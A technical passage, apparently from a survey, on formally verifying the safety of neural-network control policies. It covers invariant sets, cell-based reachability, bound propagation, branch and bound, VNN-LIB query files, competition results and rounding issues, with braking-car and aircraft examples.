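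The procedure always ends, because the number of boxes is finite, but it can end with an empty set. It may also discard safe states, because the program keeps or removes each smallest box as a whole. For example, suppose the program can't further split a box with distances from 9 to 10 metres and speeds from 9 to 10 metres per second. It must remove the whole box because a car 9 metres away at 10 metres per second can't stop in time. This also discards the state where the car is 10 metres away at 9 metres per second, although the car then needs only 8.1 metres to stop.

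Smaller boxes can preserve more of the safe set, but they take longer to process. In the method of Li and colleagues, the effort for one box grows linearly with the number of state variables, but the number of boxes grows exponentially. The program can do this work in advance and on many processors at once. Li and colleagues used a ReLU network as their dynamics model and tested the method on simulated lane keeping.

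Krasowski and colleagues describe a way to check an action without computing a full invariant set. The program predicts what happens if the system takes the action once and then follows a backup plan. The action passes if an over-approximation of all predicted states includes no harmful state and ends in a set known to be safe, such as standstill. The braking inequality is an example, with full braking as the backup plan. The check suits programs that correct a policy while it runs, but it rejects an action if the chosen backup plan fails, even if another plan, such as swerving, would have worked.

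### Logical envelopes

A symbolic proof can cover all speeds, distances and braking strengths at once, without a grid. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, builds on such proofs. It starts from a control envelope, which describes a controller that allows several actions in each state. In their main example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always allows full braking. It also allows the car to keep its relative speed if one condition holds, and to choose any acceleration within its limits if another holds.

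The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves that a car that stays within the envelope and decides at least every $T$ seconds never hits the car in front, however long the trip lasts. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and after every round of decision and motion. This invariant serves the same purpose as the control invariant set.

Another tool turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether the envelope permits a given action in a given state. The verifier then searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but makes the network output an action that fails this test. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such input exists, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, for unlimited time. This argument has the same structure as the induction above, except that a program checks the part about motion, including what happens between decisions.

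They also applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system that issues vertical advice. In some scenarios they proved that the system is safe for unlimited time, and in others they listed the regions that contain counterexamples.

The method requires someone to have written and proved a suitable envelope, which is realistic for well-studied problems such as cruise control. The resulting formulas also contain products of variables, such as the squared speed in the braking inequality. Common verifiers accept only linear constraints, so the researchers had to develop a second method to check these formulas.

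### Following the policy from cell to cell

If no invariant set is available, a verifier can examine which states a particular policy leads to. Wu and colleagues argue that this is needed in practice because proofs based on invariance have been "extremely challenging to employ beyond the simplest dynamics".

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells. For each cell $c$, a verifier determines the set $A_c$ of all actions that the policy might take somewhere in it: a list for a discrete policy, and a polytope or a range for a continuous controller. The program then works out which states can follow from any state in the cell under any action in $A_c$, and marks every cell that overlaps them. If $R_t$ is the set of cells marked at step $t$, then

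$$R_{t+1} = \{c' : c' \text{ overlaps } F(c, A_c) \text{ for some } c \in R_t\}.$$

If no cell marked up to a given step contains a harmful state, the policy is safe up to that step. If the marked cells also stop changing, the policy is safe forever, so the analysis can find an invariant set that nobody specified in advance. This set is forward invariant, meaning the system stays inside it under this particular policy, whereas a control invariant set only requires that each state has some action that keeps the system inside.

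The result is an over-approximation because the program marks a whole cell even when only a corner of it is reachable, and because it combines every state in a cell with every action in $A_c$, although the policy takes only one action in each state. The error from combining states and actions this way differs between the two kinds of policy.

Suppose the braking car is in a cell that covers distances of 15 to 16 metres from the wall and speeds of 9 to 10 metres per second. If a discrete policy always chooses −5 in this cell, the list has one entry and causes no error. If the policy chooses −5 in part of the cell and −2 in the rest, the program also pairs −2 with the cell's worst corner, 15 metres at 10 metres per second. A crash is unavoidable after choosing −2 there, so the analysis raises an alarm even if the policy always brakes fully in that corner. Splitting the cell helps because most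 of the pieces then contain only one action, but the error remains in the pieces where the policy switches between actions.

A continuous controller causes some error in the analysis of almost every cell. Suppose it brakes at 4 metres per second squared when the car drives at 10 metres per second and at 3 when it drives at 9, with the braking varying linearly in between. After one second, every car in the cell drives at exactly 6 metres per second. The program uses only the ranges, 9 to 10 for speed and 3 to 4 for braking, so it calculates a new speed between 5 and 7, a range twice as wide as the original. Smaller cells reduce the error, but almost every cell still has some.

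The policy in Julian and Kochenderfer's first example rarely switches actions within a cell. It controls a car that has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb a hill, and it can push left, push right or do nothing. The lists of possible actions for all 341,523 cells contained 344,127 actions in total, so more than 99 per cent of the cells had only one. Testing 100 random points per cell missed one of the listed actions.

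The remaining errors still limited what the analysis could prove. It proved that the car always reaches the top when a disturbance of up to 0.25 is added to its push, where a full push is 1. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the push, the car succeeded with disturbances up to 0.5.

### Vertical advice for aircraft

Julian and Kochenderfer's larger example is VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system that chooses among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Harm means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft, which the model assumes to be in level flight. The state consists of the relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time until horizontal separation is lost, and the previous advisory.

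The researchers divided these states into 3.65 million cells, using smaller cells where the difference in altitude was small. They then used a verifier to check which of the nine advisories were possible in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time, or about 0.02 seconds per query. The networks were small, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

The list of actions was finite, but pilots could respond to an advisory with any acceleration within a range, so even a single possible advisory leads to a range of next states. After "clear of conflict", a pilot may accelerate up or down by up to an eighth of gravity. After the first advisory to climb or descend, the model assumes an acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity until the aircraft complies.

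The analysis proved that no near collision can occur when starting 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation with no advisory in force. The proof depends on how pilots are assumed to behave. If they may accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity, the reachable states overlap with the harmful ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof also fails if pilots may react up to three seconds late. The system tells the pilot of an aircraft slightly below another to descend, but the pilot keeps climbing for a few seconds and ends up above the other aircraft. The system then tells the pilot to climb, just as the pilot starts to follow the earlier advice to descend. This cycle can repeat until the aircraft come too close. When the researchers prevented the system from reversing its advice more than once, the proof succeeded even with the delay.

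### Runs without an end

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) extend the analysis of discrete policies to unlimited time. This matters for tasks such as car following, which may last for hours, whereas an aircraft encounter is over after 40 seconds. They use polytopes instead of fixed cells and split each polytope by action, so their program analyses each action only in the states where it can have the highest score. This would avoid the braking car's false alarm, because the program never combines −2 with a corner where the policy chooses −5. A simpler version that analysed the network separately, and recorded only a range of observations for each action, failed on every policy they tested.

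The shape of the polytopes determined whether a proof succeeded. In a cruise control task, the policy either speeds up or slows down by 1 metre per second squared behind a car that drives at constant speed. Boxes did not record the distance between the cars and wrongly included a crash. Octagons recorded the distance, but they also recorded the cars' positions on the road, which grow without limit, so the analysis never ended. The researchers then chose shapes that record only the distance and relative speed, and reported proving 20 of 22 policies safe. With sensor errors of up to 0.05, they could prove only 5 of the 22 safe. The other 17 may still be safe, because the program either proves safety or reaches no conclusion.

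These proofs can't be right if the experiment used the starting conditions printed in the paper. Those conditions include a distance of 30 metres with a closing speed of 8 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes 32 metres to bring that speed to zero, so no policy could avoid a crash.

Wu and colleagues instead prove safety for a limited number of steps and train controllers that are easier to verify. Training begins with short runs and gradually increases the number of steps the proof must cover. They also use several controllers for different starting states, because one controller for all of them is harder to verify. Their proofs cover up to ten times as many steps as those for earlier methods. In one of their examples, a drone needs 50 safe steps to get past a series of obstacles.

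Teuber and colleagues object that a guarantee for a few seconds is often not enough, since cruise control should be safe however long the trip is. The objection is weaker for the drone if it is out of danger once it has passed the obstacles.

### A range of steering angles

The cell method covered an unlimited time horizon in one continuous example, the taxiing aircraft. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. They then computed the range of possible steering angles for each cell.

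This range covers all the images that their generator can produce for the states in the cell. Two images of the same state can lead to different steering angles, so even a very small cell would have a range of angles. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so a steering angle of 2 degrees turns it by about 2 degrees per second. If the angle could be anywhere from 2 to 4 degrees, the heading after one second would be uncertain by an additional 2 degrees. That is the width of about four cells, if the cells span the same 60 degrees as the training images.

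The analysis still succeeded, because the controller steers strongly towards the centre. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) reproduced this analysis in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* and reported 20 seconds. In a separate calculation, Katz and colleagues worked backwards from the states off the runway. The cells they could not show were safe were mostly near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn.

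These results assume that the controller acts once per second. Controllers that act more often usually perform better, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could verify them over less of the state space. The share fell from 90 per cent at one action per second to 76 per cent at ten and zero at a hundred.

They attribute the loss to errors that accumulate at every step. A rough calculation shows that these can become large. If the cells cover the 22 metres of the training images, each is about 17 centimetres wide. An aircraft with a heading error of 10 degrees drifts sideways by 87 centimetres per second, or 9 millimetres in a hundredth of a second. After one step of that length, an aircraft that started near the edge of its cell may be in the next one, so the program marks that whole cell as reachable. After a hundred steps, the marked cells can extend 17 metres to the side, although the aircraft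 has drifted less than one metre.

More frequent decisions do not necessarily make verification harder if there is no fixed grid. Bacci and colleagues tried to verify policies that balance a pole on a cart. They proved 4 of 6 safe with steps of 0.001 seconds, compared with 3 of 6 with steps of 0.02 seconds. Proofs were also faster with the shorter steps, but six policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

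ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues partly solved the problem for the taxiing aircraft by replacing the range of steering angles in each cell with a linear function of the state plus a bounded error. This preserves much of the link between state and command, including the controller's tendency to steer back towards the centre. They could then analyse a controller that acts continuously, and they classed 84 per cent of the state space as safe.

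That figure is not yet proven, because it depends on error bounds that verifiers could neither confirm nor refute for about 80 per cent of the cells. Most queries ran out of time, even with a limit of 12 hours, or ended in an error. The researchers suspect that the cause was the form of the constraint, which compares the steering angle with a function of the input, whereas verifiers usually check the output against fixed limits.

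## Proving the two conditions with verification tools

Whether a verifier can settle a query, such as those about the taxiing aircraft, depends on how it bounds the network's outputs and how the constraint is expressed.

### Lines instead of intervals

Interval bounds were too wide for the toy controller $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 0.2)$ because they ignored that both terms depend on the distance $d$. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with two linear functions of the input rather than two numbers. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools in the 2025 competition have converged on this method, combined with branch and bound.

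In the toy controller, the first ReLU is on throughout the region, so it equals $d$. The input of the second, $z = d - 0.2$, runs from −0.2 to 0.8, so this ReLU may be off or on. Two straight lines enclose its bent graph:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.8\,(z + 0.2), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and in terms of the distance it equals $0.8d$. The lower line passes through the corner, and the verifier may choose its slope $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the speed satisfies

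$$v \le d - (d - 0.2) = 0.2, \qquad v \ge d - 0.8d = 0.2d \ge 0.$$

This is the exact range, and the verifier computed it without splitting the region. With $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound would be $v \le d$, which only shows that the speed is at most 1. Because the bound depends on the slope, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, improves its slopes with gradient ascent. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

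The same calculation can bound any weighted sum of the outputs, including the difference between two scores. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with values between 0 and 1. Forward scores $3h_1 + h_2$ and left scores $3h_1 + 2h_2 + 0.5$. Taken separately, the scores range from 0 to 4 and from 0.5 to 5.5, so either could be higher. Subtracting the output weights first gives

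$$f_{\text{forward}} - f_{\text{left}} = -h_2 - 0.5 \le -0.5,$$

and left always wins. The term $3h_1$ cancels exactly, before any approximation can enlarge it. For a continuous controller, the weighted sum is the one that defines a face of the safe polytope, and the method is otherwise identical.

### Branch and bound

If the lines are too loose to prove the constraint, the verifier works through a list of pieces that initially contains only the whole region:

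1. Search the piece for a counterexample, by sampling inputs or by following the gradient towards a violation. Stop if the search succeeds.
2. Bound the outputs over the piece. Discard the piece if the bounds rule out a violation.
3. Otherwise, split the piece, add the parts to the list and continue with the next piece.

An empty list means the constraint holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which came ninth out of 13. It performs only the first two steps and returns "unknown" if they fail.

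A verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces or split a ReLU into its on and off cases. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, because halving every input once produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but $2^{128}$ for the 128 pixels of the taxiing camera. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

### A ban that no single rival can prove

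Branch and bound often takes more work for a discrete ban, because the action that outscores the forbidden one may differ between inputs. Suppose forward is forbidden and, for an input $x$ between −1 and 1, left scores $x$, right scores $-x$ and forward always scores −0.1. The better turn scores $|x|$, which is never negative, so forward never wins. But left outscores forward only where $x > -0.1$, and right only where $x < 0.1$, so neither turn does so over the whole range.

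A verifier that compares forward with one other action at a time finds that forward can outscore left by up to 0.9, and right by the same amount. Both figures are exact, so tighter bounds wouldn't help. Splitting the region at zero helps because left beats forward by at least 0.1 on the upper half, and right does so on the lower half.

Zero happens to be the midpoint here. If the region runs from −1 to 0.7, a verifier that always halves needs four pieces:

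| Piece | Action that beats forward throughout |
|---|---|
| −1 to −0.15 | right |
| −0.15 to 0.0625 | right |
| 0.0625 to 0.275 | left |
| 0.275 to 0.7 | left |

Both turns score higher than forward only between −0.1 and 0.1, and the verifier has to split the input range at a point inside that interval. If forward scored −0.001, the interval would be a hundred times narrower, and the verifier could have to keep halving the range for much longer.

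A verifier can avoid these splits by considering both rivals together. A counterexample would require $-0.1 \ge x$ and $-0.1 \ge -x$ at the same input. Adding the two inequalities gives $-0.2 \ge 0$, which is impossible. Forward always scores less than the average of the two turns, so at least one turn always scores higher than forward.

Another way to combine the rivals is to compute their maximum inside the network, using the identity

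$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, a weighted average of the two scores. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, this is the average used to prove the ban, so a verifier that adjusts its slopes can find the proof automatically. Agate, a tool in the 2026 competition, goes further and merges the network and the whole specification into a single model.

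If the scores are linear over the region and the ban holds, some weighted average of the permitted scores always proves it. ReLUs can make the scores nonlinear in such a way that no weighted average works, and the verifier then has to split the problem into cases.

A convex safe set for a continuous controller doesn't raise this difficulty, because each face has its own proof, and the verifier can use different slopes and splits for each one.

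If the safe set has a gap, the joint condition is needed again. Splitting the input region can't help if a continuous controller's output moves from one side of the gap to the other within a connected region, because some inputs in that region then produce unsafe outputs inside the gap.

### The query file

The competition supplies each problem as two files. One contains the network in ONNX, a common storage format for neural networks. The other contains the specification in VNN-LIB, which describes the counterexample as a disjunction of conjunctions. The verifier must find an input that satisfies every condition in at least one branch.

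A ban on forward forms a single branch. For a continuous controller whose safe interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, breaking either limit is enough, so each limit gets its own branch:

`(assert (or (and (>= Y0 0.5)) (and (<= Y0 -0.5))))`

This line counts an output of exactly 0.5 as a violation, although the safe set includes it. A strict inequality would avoid this, but not every tool accepts strict inequalities. For example, Agate's parser rejected them in 2026.

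Safe sets with several pieces can make the file long. A counterexample must lie outside every piece, which means violating at least one face constraint of each, so the engineer has to list every way of choosing one face per piece as a separate branch. Two triangles give $3 \times 3 = 9$ branches, and five rectangles give $4^5 = 1{,}024$. A ban on $k$ discrete actions needs at most $k$ branches.

The input part of the file may be a disjunction too, so one query can cover an input region made of several boxes.

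### How a query gets reversed

Engineers usually think of a constraint as the behaviour they want, while the file must describe the behaviour they don't want. This makes it easy to repeat the slip in the obstacle example of Marzari and colleagues, where the safe condition $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$ defines the supposedly unsafe set. Copied into VNN-LIB with non-strict inequalities, their condition becomes

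`(assert (or (and (>= Y1 Y0)) (and (>= Y2 Y0))))`

and the verifier searches for an input at which the robot behaves well. The resulting errors can go in either direction:

| What the policy does in the region | Correct query | Reversed query |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns | no counterexample | false alarm |
| Turns at some inputs, drives forward at others | counterexample | an alarm, possibly with a harmless input |
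| Always drives forward | counterexample | false proof of safety |

The last row is the dangerous one, because the worst possible policy passes. (It assumes that forward scores strictly higher than both turns.)

A subtler error is to reverse the inequalities but keep the "or". The query then reports a violation whenever forward scores at least as high as one of the two turns, so the policy passes only if both turns score higher than forward everywhere. The example with $x$ and $-x$ would fail this test, although that policy never drives forward.

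Running the file on two dummy networks with constant scores reveals all of these mistakes. In the first network, forward scores 0, left 1 and right −1, and the verifier should find no counterexample. In the second, forward scores 2 instead, and the verifier should find one. ACAS Xu selects the lowest score, so it needs the signs of these scores reversed.

The same confusion may explain the survey's definition for tools that compute reachable sets, under which a tool reports a violation when the whole reachable set lies inside the given set. If the given set is the set of safe outputs, as in the example, this containment proves safety, and the only error is calling the result a violation.

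### Three outcomes and maps of the unsafe region

If the unsafe set is defined correctly, an over-approximated output set that is disjoint from it proves the constraint. If the two sets overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive. If the output set lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every input in the region is a counterexample.

Finding a region where every input fails is useful when an engineer wants to know where a policy fails. Branch and bound can then continue after the first counterexample and label each piece of the input set safe, unsafe or undecided. If the engineer only wants to know whether the policy can fail, finding such a region adds little, because running the network once on any input in it would also have shown a failure.

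If the policy that scores the turns $x$ and $-x$ gives forward a score of 0.3, the robot drives forward wherever $|x| \le 0.3$, a stretch of length 0.6. A verifier that cuts the region into pieces of length 0.25 can label everything from −0.25 to 0.25 unsafe, which covers 83 per cent of that stretch. Pieces of length 1/32 raise the share to 94 per cent. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and computing the volume of the unsafe region exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3SAT problem.

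Marzari and colleagues compare one exact method with three approximate ones. PREMAP bounds the unsafe region with linear functions, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also rely on sampling and give probabilistic guarantees. The table shows how much of the unsafe region each method found, and how long it took, in two of the four benchmarks, VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) and Dubin's rejoin (formation flying).

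| Method | VCAS | Dubin's rejoin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% in 6,352 s | no result listed |
| PREMAP | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 78.7% in 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 85.0% in 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% in 0.3 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error in any benchmark, and the two sampling methods had errors of at most 0.5 per cent. These maps can guide retraining or show where a robot needs a backup. They don't prove that the rest of the region is safe, because an approximate map with 90 per cent coverage leaves a tenth of the unsafe inputs unmarked.

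### Constraints that don't fit the file

Some constraints compare the output with the input. The toy controller's limit $v \le 1.25d$ is one, and so are the taxiing queries. Ali ArjomandBigdeli and Stanley Bak turned the taxiing queries into a competition benchmark called LinearizeNN, in which the steering angle $f(x)$ must stay within a band around a linear function:

$$Ax + b + U_{\text{lb}} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + U_{\text{ub}}.$$

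Kaulen and colleagues attribute the workaround to limits of VNN-LIB. The proposers added a skip connection that carries the inputs unchanged past the hidden layers to the output, where another linear layer combines them with the steering angle. For the toy controller, the same method would output $v - 1.25d$, and the VNN-LIB file would only have to compare it with zero.

The ml4acopf benchmark needed a larger addition. Its network predicts how to run a power grid at the lowest cost, and the prediction must respect physical limits, such as the maximum flow on each line. Computing those flows takes sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB can't express. The proposers attached a second component to the network that calculates how much each prediction violates the limits, and the VNN-LIB file compares the result with a tolerance. This makes the constraint easy to write, but the verifier has to bound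 sines, cosines and squares as well as ReLUs.

A single query can cover more than one decision if the network includes enough components besides the policy. Each network in the benchmark cersyve contains a policy, a model of how the system moves and a learned certificate that describes a safe set. The verifier checks whether the set excludes all harmful states and whether the system stays in the set once inside it. A proof of these conditions applies only to the model of the system inside the network. In LSNC-ReLU, a related benchmark about a quadrotor, that model is a small neural network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion.

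Roy and colleagues object that these merged files are not the ones the robot runs. They also point out that merging several copies of a network into one file prevents the verifier from reusing one copy's bounds for the others. This affects the TurtleBot queries about endless turning, which contain up to twelve copies.

### What version 2.0 changed

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of VNN-LIB 2.0, announced its release on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. Users can now declare several networks in one file and specify that two are identical, or that they have the same structure but different weights. They can also refer to values inside a network and compare outputs directly with inputs, so LinearizeNN would no longer need its skip connection.

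The new grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication. An engineer can therefore state the limit $v\omega \le 2$ on a delivery robot as it stands, and even the exact rule for the car that brakes in front of a wall:

```
(declare-network car
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 5.0) (<= X[0] 10.0) (<= X[1] 30.0)))
(assert (>= X[1] (* 0.1 X[0] X[0])))
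(assert (> (+ X[0] (* 0.5 Y[0])
              (* 0.1 (+ X[0] Y[0]) (+ X[0] Y[0]))) X[1]))
```

`X[0]` is the speed, `X[1]` the distance and `Y[0]` the acceleration, which the network must already keep at −5 or above. The second assertion restricts the query to states from which the car can still stop. The last assertion describes the violation: after one second at the chosen acceleration, the car needs more room to stop than it has. The straight-line limits of the previous section are no longer necessary in the file itself.

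Published accounts differ on how much of this was impossible in version 1.0. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic as something version 1.0 couldn't express, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 provides the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Each account may be accurate for some tools, because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and each tool accepted its own variant. Neither version has sines or square roots, so ml4acopf still has to compute its flows inside the network.

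A verifier may not be able to prove every constraint that can be written, and version 2.0 of the language includes a way to declare that a tool doesn't support nonlinear arithmetic. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions of the language. Four benchmarks in the extended track required version 2.0, including one with 50 nonlinear queries about adaptive cruise control. Ladner and colleagues report that tools handled most files in the new format and fell back on the old one when they didn't recognise something. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

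### What the tools can settle

Three benchmarks from the 2025 competition are directly relevant to control. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The counts below come from the stricter of the organisers' two evaluations.

| Benchmark | Question | Queries that hold / fail | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | properties of the advisory scores | 139 / 47 | 3 of 7 |
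| LinearizeNN | does the steering angle stay in its band? | 59 / 1 | 6 of 7 |
| cersyve | is the safety certificate valid? | 6 / 6 | 1 of 6 |

Verification tools have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu properties. In 2017, the checks took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each answered all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query.

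LinearizeNN looks even easier, which is surprising because most of the error bounds in the original taxiing study remained undecided. Better tools and the skip connection may both have helped. However, the benchmark contains only 60 queries that its proposers selected, so it doesn't show that today's tools could settle all the original queries.

Certificates were harder to verify. Only α,β-CROWN solved all twelve cersyve queries, even though the networks are small, with at most about 4,000 parameters. CORA answered eleven queries correctly and one incorrectly, and finished with a score of −40.

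These figures don't show whether discrete or continuous constraints are easier, because the benchmarks also differ in network size, input region and time limit.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the running times of several tools and finds that those based on bound propagation scale better than exact solvers as the number of queries grows. All its benchmark policies choose from discrete actions, so it provides no evidence about continuous commands. It may also provide little evidence about bans. Most of the queries concern robustness to sensor noise, which normally permits only the original action, so a verifier can check each rival action separately. The ACAS Xu part uses property $\phi_1$, which doesn't compare actions but limits one score to 1,500, mathematically the same kind of limit an engineer would place on a continuous output.

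The survey also lists nnenum and PyRAT as sound without calling them complete. Their developers describe both as complete for ReLU networks.

Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 random 3SAT puzzles into networks, using a construction much like the one in the hardness proof. The problem is NP-hard, but three tools solved all 100 because random puzzles of this size are far from the worst case. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. It samples inputs, estimates the range of outputs from them, and reports that a constraint holds if the estimated range doesn't overlap the unsafe set. Its developer acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

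### Rounding near a tie and near a limit

Rounding turns a narrow lead into a tie more easily when the scores are large. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If forward scores 1000.00001 and left scores 1000.00002 in exact arithmetic, both round to 1,000. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic can correctly prove that left scores higher, but a program that breaks ties by choosing the first action, here forward, will still drive forward.

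Rounding also depends on the order of the additions, which may differ between processors. During the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a constraint on one machine but not on another. They therefore evaluated the results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The second evaluation swapped NNV and nnenum in the ranking and raised the number of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong from 55 to 437.

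A tolerance creates its own problem because it changes the condition being checked. Suppose a controller's highest speed is 0.49995 and the limit is 0.5. The constraint holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input that produces this speed would count as a counterexample, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right.

In 2026 the organisers dropped the tolerance for inputs and ran every reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the constraint without any tolerance, they accepted the counterexample over any tool's claim of a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported it received full points, but the result didn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference output is also rounded.

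The fixed tolerance of 0.0001 is a definite speed or angle for a continuous controller, but a discrete policy's scores have no unit. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can therefore raise a gap between them from below the tolerance to above it without changing any decision.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, engineers choose the arithmetic by declaring a type. With `float32`, the query concerns the rounded computation. With `real`, as in the braking example, the verifier is allowed to ignore rounding, so its proof may not hold for the running network. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs.

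A rounding error also has different physical consequences for discrete and continuous actions. It can make a discrete policy drive into the wall instead of turning left when the two actions' scores are nearly tied, but it changes a continuous controller's speed by perhaps a ten-millionth of a metre per second. An engineer can allow for that change by proving a speed limit of 0.499 instead of 0.5, which hardly restricts the controller. For a discrete policy, the engineer has to prove a margin between the scores. If the scores vary continuously and the policy switches between a safe and an unsafe action inside the region, no margin can be proved, because the two scores are equal at the switch. The engineer then has to exclude a strip around the switching point from the region or retrain the policy so that it switches somewhere else.

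## Binned actions and actions with parameters

Some policies fall between discrete and continuous. They may choose the value of a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, from a finite list, or choose a type of action from a list and then output a real number for it.

### Scoring a list of values

To bin an action, an engineer divides its range into intervals and has the policy score one value from each. A steering range from −0.5 to 0.5 radians might become the list −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If an obstacle makes every angle between −0.2 and 0.2 unsafe, 0 is the only value on the list to ban, and the constraint is an ordinary ranking condition. The policy can also jump from −0.25 to 0.25, which a continuous network can't do.

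This works only if the robot executes exactly the listed value. If software smooths the commands, or the wheels need time to turn, the robot steers through the forbidden angles on its way from one side to the other.

A finer list of angles approximates continuous control more closely but makes the query longer. With 256 evenly spaced angles, 102 lie inside the forbidden band, so the query needs 102 branches of 154 inequalities each, or 15,708 in total. For a continuous controller, the same band needs one branch with two inequalities.

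### Several quantities at once

With $k$ values in each of $n$ dimensions, there are $k^n$ combined actions. A robot arm with seven commands and 256 values for each has $256^7$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, combined actions. No network can have that many outputs. Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort of masking, which means removing unsafe actions before the policy chooses, grows linearly with the number of actions. At a million checks per second, checking all of the arm's actions for one decision would take about 2,300 years.

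Scoring each dimension separately avoids this. The arm's network then has $7 \times 256 = 1{,}792$ outputs, and the robot executes the top-scoring value in each dimension. But if each value has its own safe or unsafe label, the permitted combinations always form a grid, in which every permitted value in one dimension can occur with every permitted value in another.

Labels for single values can't exactly capture a limit on a combination of values. For example, the delivery robot's speed times its turn rate may not exceed 2. If it chooses among speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and turn rates of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then 12 of the 16 pairs are safe. Such labels can permit at most eight of the safe pairs without also permitting an unsafe one, by banning either the two higher speeds or the two higher turn rates.

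A verifier can still check the exact limit, because a query can refer to both lists. For the unsafe pair of speed 4 and turn rate 1, a counterexample is an input at which 4 is the top-scoring speed and 1 is the top-scoring turn rate. Each of the four unsafe pairs gives one branch of six inequalities. But for the arm, there may again be far too many unsafe combinations to list.

Separate scores cause a further problem if the policy samples its actions. Suppose it picks speed 2 or 4 with equal probability and, independently, turn rate 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. It then picks the unsafe pair (4, 1) a quarter of the time. It can't mix the safe pairs (4, 0.5) and (2, 1) without sometimes picking (4, 1) too.

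The policy can instead choose the quantities one at a time, so that the labels for the second depend on the value chosen for the first. After the policy chooses speed 4, only the turn rates 0.25 and 0.5 remain. This method expresses the limit exactly and needs at most 1,792 checks for the arm, but each check must determine whether a partial choice can still lead to a safe action. If the delivery robot must turn at 0.75 or more to miss an obstacle, speeds 3 and 4 leave no safe turn rate, so the program has to rule them out before the policy chooses a speed.

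### The cost of coarse lists

A short list of actions can force a policy to act more strongly than necessary, as in the braking car example. Suppose the car can only brake fully or coast. At 10 metres per second and 19 metres from the wall, it must brake fully, although braking at 0.41 metres per second squared would be enough for now. If it then coasts whenever that is safe, it brakes for a second, coasts for a second, brakes again and stops 4 metres short of the wall. A continuous controller could brake steadily at 2.63 metres per second squared and stop right in front of the wall.

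A list may also contain no safe value. If a robot can pass between two obstacles only at steering angles from 0.12 to 0.18 radians, the nearest values in a list with steps of 0.1 are 0.1 and 0.2, and both cause a collision. An evenly spaced list is certain to contain a safe value only if its steps are no larger than the width of the safe interval. The list grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If the safe interval covers a tenth of the range in each of seven dimensions, 11 values per dimension are enough, but they form 19.5 million combinations.

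An engineer can keep a separate fail-safe controller for such cases. Krasowski and colleagues used one in their experiments. It chose from the continuous range, so it could pick an action missing from the policy's list. For discrete policies, they had to leave out the training variants that learn from the corrected action, because the policy had no output for that action.

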